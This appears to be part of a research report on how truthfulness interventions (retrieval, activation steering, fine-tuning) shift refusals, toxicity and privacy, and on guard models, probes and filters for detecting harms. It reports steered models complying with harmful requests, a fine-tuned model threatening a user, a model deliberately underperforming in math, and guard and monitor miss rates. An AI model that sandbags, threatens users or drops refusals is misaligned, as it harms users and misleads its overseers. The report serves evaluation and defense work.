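When the original rate of unsafe answers is low, a test needs many harmful requests to detect a rise. In An and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or roughly 20 extra unsafe answers. With 300 questions, the developer would expect about one unsafe answer without documents and two with them, and couldn't tell that difference from chance.

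The choice of classifier also matters. The three that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used agreed only moderately. One of them flagged fraud and financial crime far less often than the others, so a bank that relied on it alone could miss the answers that concern it most.

The developer should also test any filter on the complete system. Nawal and colleagues used a safety classifier to filter the answers of their web-reading models, which reduced the share of requests that got a harmful answer to 5.1%. With the same models and filter but no web pages, the share was 3.6%. The filter also had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, so a developer who adds one has to measure how many good answers it blocks.

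A new search tool, a different model or a large addition to the documents can change the results again. If a company adds its personnel files to an assistant that previously searched only product manuals, the earlier privacy test no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

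## What else changes when a model is trained or steered to be truthful?

Retrieval gives a model better material to answer from without changing the model. Further training alters the model's parameters, and steering shifts its internal activations while it runs. Both can make answers more truthful, but they may also affect how the model handles harmful requests, stereotypes or private information.

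### How steering works

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates that list layer by layer. In a model with eight billion parameters, the list has about 4,000 numbers. The lists for true statements tend to differ from those for false ones in a consistent way, and steering makes use of the difference. A simple method works like this:

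1. Collect questions, each with a true and a false answer.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for the true answers, and subtract the average for the false ones. The result is a direction for truthfulness.
4. When somebody uses the model, add a multiple of this direction to its activations.

An activation a then becomes a + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the steering. For example, with two numbers instead of 4,000, if the average activation is (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones, v is (2, −1). At α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 3) becomes (2, 2.5). A negative α pushes the model toward falsehoods. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can switch it off at any time.

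The direction v may capture more than truthfulness. If the true answers in step 1 are also more detailed than the false ones, v will partly capture detail. It can also overlap with directions for unrelated traits. The cosine between two directions measures this overlap, with 0 for none and 1 for identical directions. If the directions for truthfulness and left-leaning political answers had a cosine of 0.1, shifting the model ten units toward truthfulness would also shift it one unit toward left-leaning answers.

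### Truthfulness and refusals in Llama 3

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction for hallucination by training a very small add-on that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then steered the model the opposite way at different strengths. At each strength, they measured its score on held-out TruthfulQA questions and how often it complied with two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

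| Strength of steering toward truthfulness | TruthfulQA score | Complied with AdvBench requests | Complied with StrongReject requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (toward hallucination) | 10.7 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

No setting clearly improved truthfulness while leaving refusals intact. At strength 2, the score rose by 1.2 points, or at most ten of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and the model complied with 11 of 500 AdvBench requests, up from about four. Either change could be due to chance. At strength 3, the score was 5.8 points higher than at the start, but the model complied with more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests.

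Two published steering methods, ITI and TruthX, also made the model more truthful and more compliant. With ITI, Llama 2 chat models complied with 26% of the AdvBench requests at 7 billion parameters, 9% at 13 billion and 21% at 70 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report rates for the same models without steering, but An and colleagues found that the 7-billion and 70-billion models gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% and 0.5% of harmful questions when given no documents. The two studies used different questions, but the gap is so large that steering probably explains much of it.

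Part of the conflict may come from how Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness, which is giving correct answers while withholding as little harmless information as possible. By this definition, a model that declines less often can count as more truthful. In one of their examples, the ordinary model declines a question about race and crime, while the "truthful" one gives crime rates for six groups. Four of those rates contain the digits 444, which suggests that the model made them up. Such an answer is more forthcoming than a refusal but probably less truthful.

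### An explanation and a remedy

A model of this size has about a thousand attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the heads that promote false answers, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the right and the wrong answer fell:

C = drop for the wrong answer − drop for the right answer

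If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, C is 0.4, so the head favors the wrong answer. The same kind of comparison for refusals showed that some heads contributed to both hallucinations and refusals. Steering toward truthfulness reduced the influence of these shared heads, and the model refused less.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrow. The researchers looked for refusal heads using 157 harmful requests that the steered model had already complied with. The overlap might be smaller for requests that the model still refused.

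Their remedy applies to fine-tuning rather than steering. At each fine-tuning step, it removes the part of the parameter change that would affect features involved in refusals. They tried it while training Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Complied with AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.8 | 0.77% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 9.23% |
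| Lighter fine-tuning of a few added parameters (LoRA) | 33.2 | 2.88% |
| Fine-tuning with the remedy | 36.5 | 0.58% |

The remedy prevented the loss of refusals that came with ordinary fine-tuning, which is useful in itself. The gain in truthfulness was only 1.7 points, or about 14 questions. It remains unclear whether a developer could protect refusals in this way and still get a gain as large as the one from strong steering. (The starting score of 34.8 is not comparable with the 14.4 in the steering experiment.)

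### Does strong steering simply damage the model?

Any model will stop working properly if a developer shifts its activations far enough. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test general ability at each steering strength, and some of their sample answers open with garbled words. Steering may have just impaired the model rather than made it more truthful and less cautious.

The rising TruthfulQA score doesn't rule this out. Because the questions target popular misconceptions, a model that has learned those misconceptions can do worse than chance. In the usual single-answer format, with four or five options, random guessing would get 20% to 25% right. If the steering experiment used a similar format, steering could have raised the score from 14.4 to that range just by confusing the model so that it answered at random. The highest score, 26.1, was only slightly above that range.

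The harmful answers are better evidence that the model still worked. A thoroughly broken model would write nonsense, which a safety classifier would be unlikely to flag, but this one produced harmful answers to three-quarters of the AdvBench requests. General damage also wouldn't explain why the effect of steering depends on the trait. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering toward some traits made models comply with more harmful requests, while steering toward others made them comply with fewer. The difference depended mainly on how the trait's direction overlapped with the model's direction for refusal.

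Strong steering therefore seems to have weakened refusals specifically. It is less certain how much more truthful the model became, and a simple test of general knowledge at each steering strength would have helped to settle this.

### A broader test of side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for a much wider range of side effects. They used five methods to steer three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) toward one goal at a time, such as fewer hallucinations or less bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 sets of questions covering nine areas, including refusals, reasoning, flattery, moral judgment and political views.

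They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that the steering achieved:

effectiveness = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For side effects, they take the change in every score outside the target area, square the changes, average them and take the square root. They call the result entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²)

Suppose steering raises the target score from 60% to 70% and changes four other scores by +3, −3, 0 and −10 points. Effectiveness is 10/40, or 25%, and entanglement is √((9 + 9 + 0 + 100)/4), or about 5.4 points. The changes are squared so that the +3 and −3 don't cancel out, as they would in a plain average (−2.5 points). An improvement therefore counts the same as a deterioration of the same size. High entanglement means that steering has changed the other scores a lot, but a developer has to look at the individual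 scores to see whether the changes are harmful.

The study tests steering for both factuality and faithfulness, which this report treats as separate problems. Steering for factuality, tested on questions from Wikipedia, had almost no effect in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama two of the five methods raised accuracy by roughly half. Steering for faithfulness to a supplied text worked more often, but the results depended heavily on the model.

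Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement. For hallucination as a whole, this ratio was above 1 in only two of the 15 combinations of model and method. In Gemma it was negative for four of the five methods, so steering against hallucination increased it. A developer cannot yet apply these methods to a new model and expect them to work.

When steering reduced hallucinations, it usually changed little else. Reasoning was especially stable, with entanglement below 2 points whatever the goal of the steering. The main exceptions were in Gemma and Llama, where steering for faithfulness caused large swings in stereotyping and in political answers, which moved left in Gemma and right in Llama. Across the study, steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28 points to the left and 25 to the right of each model's starting point. Developers therefore can't apply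 a standard correction for political side effects, because even the direction of the shift depends on the model.

Conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that resemble the ones it is meant for, often preserved the benefit with fewer side effects. But steering Llama-3.1-8B for faithfulness in this way still made it refuse somewhat less often, do worse on moral questions and give far more biased answers on ToxiGen, where it had to agree or disagree with toxic statements about minorities.

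### Why both studies can be right

Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering for truthfulness eliminated most refusals, while Siu and colleagues found that it usually changed little. Much of the difference probably comes from the strength of the steering. In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues discarded every setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Mahmoud and colleagues set no such limit, and at their mild setting refusals also changed only slightly.

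The choice of model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that refused less often under conditional steering, is closely related to the Llama-3-8B that Mahmoud and colleagues used. A developer who had read only the results for Qwen would have had little warning that refusals could drop.

The two teams also extracted their directions from different material. One used popular misconceptions, while the other used Wikipedia facts and documents with missing or contradictory information. Both describe their directions as being for or against hallucination, but the directions may not point the same way. A developer therefore has to measure side effects for the exact model, direction and strength it will deploy. Both teams worked with open models far smaller than today's leading ones, because steering requires access to activations, which companies don't usually give to outsiders.

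### Steering for several goals at once

If one direction disturbs another, a developer can try to steer for both goals together. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learned separate directions for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and adjusted them to be as close to right angles as possible, so that moving along one hardly moves the model along the others. They also added a gate for each direction, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly it acts on each token:

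new activation = a + G₁(a)v₁ + G₂(a)v₂ + G₃(a)v₃

The gates prevent the steering from changing text that needs no correction. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on 100 toxic texts and 0.08 on 100 neutral ones.

Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on ToxiGen, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ, a test of social bias. Truthfulness and low toxicity therefore don't have to conflict. But the ToxiGen score improved because Nguyen and colleagues also steered against toxicity, so the result doesn't show that steering for truthfulness alone would have helped. All three tests were multiple-choice, so they measure what a model recognizes better than what it writes.

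The benefit may also be smaller for a model that already behaves well. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the chat version of the same model, but could not reproduce the original data exactly. Before any steering, the chat version scored 63.0 on TruthfulQA and 89.0 on ToxiGen, both higher than the base model's scores after steering. One method of steering for all three goals lowered these scores to 54.0 and 81.0. Two other methods in the paper worked better, so the results are a reason to test each method on the model that users will get, rather than to give up on joint steering.

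### More truthful from memory, less faithful to a document

Truthfulness methods can also weaken faithfulness, which factuality evaluation often measures too. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. ITI and TruthX steer the model, while DoLa and ICD change how it chooses its next word. DoLa compares the model's predictions with those of its earlier layers, and ICD compares them with those of a version that hallucinates more.

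To measure faithfulness, the researchers gave the model false statements and asked a question that it could answer correctly only by accepting them. For example, they told the model that Stan Lee created a wrestling show and that the official language of the United States is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the wife of the show's creator is a citizen. A faithful model answers "German". The last column of the table gives accuracy on such questions when the prompt also contains ten worked examples.

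| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Faithful to the supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 63.8% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 65.3% | 32.7% |

TruthX raised the TruthfulQA score by 16.6 points but the FActScore by only 1.5, so most of its gain on short questions about misconceptions did not carry over to biographies. It also cost the model more than half of its faithfulness. DoLa and ITI made the model less faithful without improving either of the two factuality scores. (DoLa also increased the number of invented package names in the study of programming tools.)

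Some of the gains in a larger model, Llama-2-13B-chat, may come from answering fewer prompts, which FActScore doesn't penalize. DoLa and ICD raised its FActScore from 52.5% to about 60%, but the share of prompts it answered fell from 77% to 56% with DoLa and 47% with ICD. Declining more prompts may still prevent harm, but it doesn't mean the model expresses its knowledge more accurately.

Bi and colleagues attribute the loss of faithfulness to overconfidence. The methods make the model rely more on what it learned in training and less on a text that contradicts it. This could be useful when the text is propaganda, but it is a problem when the text is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, which is a common reason for adding retrieval. A developer who combined a method like TruthX with web search might get a system that finds current news but still gives an outdated answer.

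The test can't distinguish these two situations, because all the statements that contradict the model's knowledge are false. To tell them apart, researchers would have to add true updates and check whether the model accepts them while still questioning the false claims.

Steering doesn't always have this effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested their steered model on questions with documents that contradict common knowledge. They had not used these questions to find their steering directions. The steered model got 56.9% right, compared with 51.2% for a version trained on preferences and 48.7% for one that had only examples in its prompt. Their gates may help by limiting the steering to the tokens that need it.

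### What ordinary preference training changes

Most developers train models on human preferences to make them more helpful and less offensive. The results can show whether truthfulness, toxicity and privacy tend to improve together, but not what factuality training does, because preference training usually isn't aimed at factuality.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The models learned to imitate the better answers in the first stage and to prefer them to the worse ones in the second. The researchers tested the models before training and after each stage. The percentages in the table are averages relative to the starting values.

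| Measure | Change after both stages | When most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral acts | 31% better | Improved in both stages |
| Toxicity | Negligible | Slight rise in the first stage, slight fall in the second |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 25% worse | First stage |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | First stage |
| Privacy leakage | 12% higher | Second stage |

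Truthfulness, toxicity and privacy changed by different amounts and at different times. A developer who tested only the moral judgments would have concluded that the training had improved the models in every respect.

The data partly explain the result for toxicity. Perspective scored 5.7% of the better answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the worse ones. Training the models to imitate the better answers therefore taught them some abuse, while training them to prefer those answers to the worse ones taught them to avoid some.

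Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because the training rewarded agreeing with the user. The same tendency could explain some of the improvement in ethics. The correct answer was always "yes" in the ethics test, which asked whether immoral acts were against human morality, and never "yes" in the stereotype test. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would therefore do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes without any change in its values.

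The privacy test is also narrow. A user tells the model personal information, asks it to keep the information private, and then asks for it, so the only person who sees the "leak" is the one who supplied the information. The test measures whether a model follows an earlier instruction when a later one contradicts it. That matters for shared assistants, but it provides little evidence about whether a model will reveal addresses it memorized in training.

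These models are old and small, and commercial developers now use more varied data and add separate safety training. The study is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that one improvement will lead to the others.

### What other safety measures change

*From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines what else changes when a model is given a defense against a specific harm. Its framework, CrossRiskEval, compares 14 models that already have a defense with the same models without it. The 12 defenses aim at safety, fairness or privacy. None aims at factuality, which is also not among the nine risks measured.

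All four fairness defenses increased privacy leakage, by 18% to 71%. To measure leakage, the researchers asked the models for email addresses from a public collection of company emails and counted the exact matches. All five safety defenses also increased leakage, four of them significantly, by 3% to 52%. Yet three of those four models refused direct questions about private information more often, so a developer who tested only such refusals would have thought that privacy had improved.

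Defenses against other harms hardly changed toxicity, and none of the changes from fairness or privacy defenses was statistically significant. One defense that used differentially private training left toxicity almost unchanged but made the model comply with 45% more requests for help with illegal or harmful acts. This is another reason to measure toxicity and compliance with such requests separately.

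All of these percentages are relative, so an increase of 71% can be small in absolute terms if few addresses leaked before. The significance tests are also easy to pass, because Meng and colleagues ran the same questions five times, which measures how much the answers vary between runs but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions. Even a change of 0.49% counts as significant. The large and consistent increases in leakage are more convincing than the many small effects.

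### Training for factuality itself

The most relevant experiment would measure a model's toxicity and privacy leakage before and after training it to be factual. Few such studies seem to exist. Research on factuality training mostly reports factuality, and researchers who study side effects mostly look at other kinds of training.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) is an early example of training a model to be truthful. It used Llama 2 to write several responses to a prompt and ranked them automatically by factuality, either by comparing their claims with reference texts or by using the model's own confidence. It then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked responses. On topics outside the training set, a larger share of the model's claims were correct than after general preference training.

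These two rankings could have opposite effects on privacy, though researchers still have to test this prediction. Suppose a model writes two biographies of a woman, and one includes her real home address, which the model has memorized. A ranking based on an encyclopedia would count the address as unsupported and favor the biography without it. A ranking based on confidence might favor the one with the address, because models usually assign high confidence to what they have memorized. Two developers could then report the same gain in factuality even though one model had become less likely to reveal private information and the other more likely.

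The closest evidence on harmful requests comes from Zhan and colleagues, whose search agents became more harmful when trained for accuracy alone but not when trained for safety as well. This fits the results on steering. Side effects are likely if developers ignore the other goal, but often avoidable if they include it.

A proper test would also need a control group, because almost any fine-tuning can affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini threatened to kill a user for voting after it was fine-tuned on Dolly, a general set of instructions, while the original model made no such threat. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training on common-sense questions raised compliance with AdvBench requests twelvefold. If a model became more toxic after factuality training, the cause might be the focus on factuality or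 just the extra training. Researchers could separate the two by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of training on the same prompts, but with the preferred answers chosen at random.

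## Could one detector find all of these harms?

A developer who adds search to a model, steers it or trains it further has to retest it for several harms. Once people use the system, the developer also needs a way to check answers as the model writes them. One detector for falsehoods, private information, abuse and propaganda would be cheaper to build and run than four. Whether it could work depends on what information it needs for each harm.

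### What each check has to consult

Detecting each of these harms requires different information. For the sentence "Ada Verrin has epilepsy", about an invented chemist, a factuality check requires evidence about her health. A privacy check depends on who will read the sentence, since her doctor may know about the illness and her neighbors may not. A toxicity check depends on the wording and whom it targets. To find an influence campaign, an investigator has to compare many messages and see who posts them and when.

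Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, write the privacy rule as a function. They base it on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information goes to people who may appropriately have it:

ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if it is appropriate to disclose attribute a to somebody in role ρ, and 0 if not

For Verrin, ψ(epilepsy, doctor) = 1 and ψ(epilepsy, neighbor) = 0. A factuality check gives the same verdict for both readers because the sentence is equally true for each. Used as a privacy decision, that verdict must be wrong for one of them, even with perfect evidence about her health.

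| Check | What it has to consult | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Reliable evidence about the world | A misleading selection of true facts | A true statement too obscure for the source |
| Privacy | Whose information it is, who will read it and what that reader may know | A rare surname that looks like the name of a mineral | The launch date of a product |
| Toxicity | The wording, its target and the conversation so far | A polite falsehood about a minority | An article that quotes a slur to criticize it |
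| Influence campaign | Many messages, the accounts behind them and their timing | An operator who varies the wording and uses a downloaded model | Members of a real association who all post its open letter |

### One post, four checks

Suppose a customer wants to drive Verrin off a school board and asks a model for a post for a neighborhood forum. The model writes:

> Ada Verrin left Aarhus University in 2010. She has epilepsy. People like her are a burden on the rest of us. As her neighbor, I have signed the petition to remove her from the school board.

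According to an encyclopedia, she left in 2008. She does have epilepsy, but only her family and her doctor know. The customer has ordered 300 versions of the post, each in the name of a different invented neighbor.

| Sentence | Factuality | Privacy | Toxicity | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She left in 2010 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| She has epilepsy | "Not supported", since the encyclopedia doesn't mention it | Flag | Pass | Pass |
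| People like her are a burden | Pass, as an opinion | Pass | Flag, especially if the check also reads the sentence before | Pass |
| I have signed the petition | No source to compare it with | Pass | Pass | Flag, but only after a comparison with the other 299 posts |

If the developer blocks the whole post when any check flags a sentence, the factuality check is enough. This is an advantage of a single detector, because one harmful answer can have several things wrong with it. But the factuality check works here partly because the model got a date wrong. If the model had written the correct year, 2008, the check would have flagged only the epilepsy, and a checker with access to Verrin's medical records would have passed that too. Correcting the year instead of blocking the post would leave the other three harms in place.

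### Guard models with many categories

Guard models are the closest thing to a universal detector in common use. A guard model is a classifier that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and sorts them into hazard categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes one with 14 categories, all but one from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium. This guard is a language model that outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that apply.

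Three of the categories involve false statements. These are defamation, elections (incorrect information about how, when or where to vote) and specialized advice, which includes telling people that dangerous activities are safe. Privacy and hate have separate categories. No category covers factual error in general, so an invented court decision or a wrong retirement year counts as "safe". Meta warns that judging defamation and election claims may require up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where those hazards matter a lot.

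In Meta's own tests on English answers, the guard caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 20 of 1,000 English answers were harmful, the guard would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 108, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the subject, however. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) ran the older Llama Guard 3 on answers to ordinary math, coding and general questions, and the guard flagged fewer than 0.1% of them. Das and Fioretto tested Llama Guard 4 on an insurance assistant and gave it the rules on who may receive which information. It flagged every single-prompt attempt to get private information, but also 76% of the harmless prompts.

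In longer conversations, the guard missed 65% of the attempts and flagged all of the harmless conversations. Reversing its verdicts would have given better results, so they probably depended on something other than the privacy rules, such as open talk about insurance details.

Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* gives Meta's results by category for an older guard that handles text with images. The measure is F1, which combines recall R (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags) with precision P (the share of its flags that are right):

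F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Category | F1 |
|---|---|
| Defamation | 0.967 |
| Elections | 0.957 |
| Hate | 0.894 |
| Privacy | 0.847 |
| Specialized advice | 0.764 |

Surprisingly, the guard did better on defamation and elections, which depend on facts, than on hate, which depends mostly on wording. This may be because it recognizes the wording of an accusation without checking whether the accusation is true. A developer could test this by writing the same sentence about two mayors, saying that each went to prison for fraud, when only one did. A guard that flags both sentences is detecting accusations, true or false, and would block accurate news about the mayor who went to prison.

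### One model with several sets of rules

A fixed list of categories doesn't suit a developer whose rules differ from Meta's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two guard models that read a written policy together with the text, reason about how the policy applies and give a verdict. A developer can write one policy for hate and another for personal information, and change either without retraining the model. This is useful for new harms, which have few labeled examples. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks.

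OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of the texts right, GPT-5 Thinking 43.2% and OpenAI's best internal model 52.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong. A model with 90% accuracy on each of seven policies would get every label right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

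A developer could also write a policy against false statements. But without web access, the larger guard answered only 14.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and got 82.2% wrong, so it would be a poor judge of obscure facts. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, though, and recognizing a wrong answer can be easier than producing the right one. A leading model of late 2026 with web search would do far better. Its search results would supply the evidence needed to check facts, which a check for insults mostly doesn't need.

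IBM's Granite Guardian shows this difference. It checks one criterion at a time, which the user chooses. It needs only the conversation to judge harm, but it also needs the documents to judge "groundedness", which is faithfulness to a source. In an example from IBM, an answer says a film was first shown on December 24, 1922. The document gives that date as the birthday of the man who showed the film, and dates the showing to 1964. Without the document, the model could catch the error only if it had learned about the film in training. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a smaller model specialized for checking groundedness, which takes a claim and a document and cites the document in its verdict.

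IBM also shows how a user can add a rule for personal information. In its example, someone offers their own social security number, and the guard flags the message, which is correct under that rule. But if the person needs the number on a tax form, using it is not a leak. The rule would have to specify who receives the number and why.

Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* reports that the model has an F1 of 0.79 on safety and a balanced accuracy of 0.76 on groundedness. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on problematic texts and on acceptable ones, so guessing gives 0.5.) Compared with version 3.3, the model's score for detecting faulty commands to other software rose from 0.74 to 0.79, but its safety score fell from 0.81 to 0.79. A developer who upgrades for one improvement therefore has to retest the detector's other functions.

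Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard each use a single model, but they run a separate test for each harm. A future agent could go further by searching the web for evidence, looking up access rights and comparing thousands of posts. That could save a developer from maintaining four systems, but they would still have to give the agent access to all that information, write a rule for each harm and measure the agent's accuracy on each.

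### Probes that read a model's activations

Perhaps a single test could work inside the model, if harmful answers of every kind left a similar trace in its activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for such traces. In its simplest form, it computes

score = w · a + b

where a is the activation, w is a direction learned from labeled examples, and b is a constant. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If falsehood and abuse had the same direction, one probe would find both. If the directions were unrelated, a probe for falsehoods would be little better than a coin toss at finding abuse.

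Probes can be accurate and efficient. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combined signals from several layers into a detector of harmful content that outperformed open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. SingProbe checks for harmful requests, unsafe answers and hallucinations in one pass, adding less than 0.5% overhead to running the model. On eight collections of safe and unsafe answers, its average F1 was 0.873, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard model. According to the technical report, it is also competitive with specialized hallucination detectors.

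SingProbe is strong evidence for sharing the machinery, but it still gives separate scores. Its developers trained the three outputs on different labels and added up their errors:

total error = w₁ × error on requests + w₂ × error on unsafe answers + w₃ × error on hallucinations

During training, a task gets more weight when its recent errors are high compared with those on the other tasks. For hallucinations, correct answers and honest refusals count as good and invented answers count as bad. For safety, an answer counts as bad if it is harmful. An accurate answer to a dangerous question should therefore get a low score for hallucination and a high score for harm, and averaging the two could hide the danger.

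*The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a method that its authors first developed to detect leaks of confidential text. The method adds a sentence such as "This response contains information that is unsupported" and measures the probability the model assigns to it. It also worked for toxic requests and hallucinations, but the researchers wrote a new sentence and trained a new probe for each task, so no single detector had to work across tasks.

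Probes trained on one kind of falsehood can also detect other kinds. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained only on falsehoods about a conversation's context also detected false statements that models made about themselves. Their AUROC on politically motivated falsehoods was at least 98% for every model except the smallest, but it was only 63% on a model that deliberately underperformed in math.

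This is encouraging for detecting lies, but there is little reason to expect similar results for private facts. If a model has memorized somebody's home address, the address is true according to its training data, so a good lie probe should not flag it. The probe would also not flag an honest mistake, which a factuality check should catch.

Das and Fioretto provide the most direct evidence on privacy. They found that a probe for general harmfulness did poorly at detecting attempts to obtain private information. The probes they trained for two different privacy settings had almost unrelated directions, so one probe wasn't enough even for privacy.

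Their specialized probe made no errors on single prompts to the insurance assistant, but the test was easier than it sounds. They combined about 80 prompts with 200 customer profiles and ensured only that no exact combination appeared in both training and testing. A test example could therefore pair a prompt used in training with a new profile.

Hallucination detectors have had similar problems with their tests. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that some methods requiring extra runs of the model scored near chance on RAGTruth, a benchmark that tests whether answers agree with their source documents. The paper argues that how researchers build a benchmark can inflate a detector's results. A developer should therefore test any probe on material from another source before relying on it.

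### Filters for personal data

Dedicated privacy tools take the simpler approach of looking for particular kinds of information. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open model, finds and masks eight kinds, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. On a standard test, it found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal information. It can run on a user's own computer, so the text doesn't have to leave the machine to be masked.

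In OpenAI's own example, an email about a product, the filter masks the names, the email address and the phone number, but it also wrongly masks the product's launch date, which isn't personal information. The filter also doesn't determine who may read the text. If a hospital masked every name in a letter to the patient's own doctor, the letter would be useless. Masking names can also fail to hide someone's identity, since a letter that says "the mayor's youngest son is in rehab" identifies him without naming him. OpenAI states that the filter is only one component of a privacy system and does not guarantee anonymity.

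People's names can be hard to detect. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into short texts that make sense with either reading. In one example, somebody finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site. Adomite is a real surname, but popular models took it for a substance, probably because adamite is a mineral.

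The 12 models found between 59% and 87% of these names. Eleven of them found at least 96% of common American first names. GPT-5 found 87% of the names that resemble places but only 12% of those that resemble minerals. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognized only 66% of the difficult names they saw, so ordinary documents should cause fewer misses. Still, the company's filter protects people with unusual surnames less than people with common ones such as Williams, even if the company runs it repeatedly.

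World knowledge can help, since a model that has learned that Adomite is a surname is more likely to mask it. But it is not enough, as GPT-5 found 72% of the difficult names overall, while the smaller GPT-5-mini found 86%. The newer Gemini 3.0 models found 92% to 93% without false detections, so the leading models may no longer have much of this weakness.

Pham and colleagues also tested parts of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. Claude first summarizes each conversation and should leave out all names. Later, Claude rates summaries for privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5, and Clio discards those below 3. When a user asked for a paraphrase of a text, 3.9% of the summaries contained the difficult name. When the user also asked to keep the name intact, the figure rose to 18.2%, because Claude sometimes followed that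 request when summarizing.

The second check was also weaker for these names. Summaries that leaked a difficult name averaged a privacy rating of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for common names. For names that resemble minerals, the average was 3.4, high enough to pass. Clio normally rates summaries of whole groups of conversations and drops small groups, so fewer names would reach its final reports. But the test shows that when the same model writes and checks the text, it may miss the same name twice.

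### How institutions divide the work

Standards bodies and developers already separate most of these harms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 12 risks in its 2024 Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). MLCommons uses its hazard categories in AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots' answers to risky prompts. The table uses Llama Guard 4's categories for MLCommons. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard has sections like those of a system card.

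| Harm | NIST | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in general | Confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination) | No category | "Hallucinations" |
| Disclosure of personal information | Data privacy | Privacy | Two kinds of personal data under "Disallowed content" |
| Abuse of people or groups | Split between hateful content, abusive content and harmful bias | Hate | Hate and harassment under "Disallowed content", stereotypes under "Fairness and bias" |
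| Misinformation and propaganda | Information integrity | Only false information about voting | No section of its own, but disinformation prompts among the tests of getting around safeguards |

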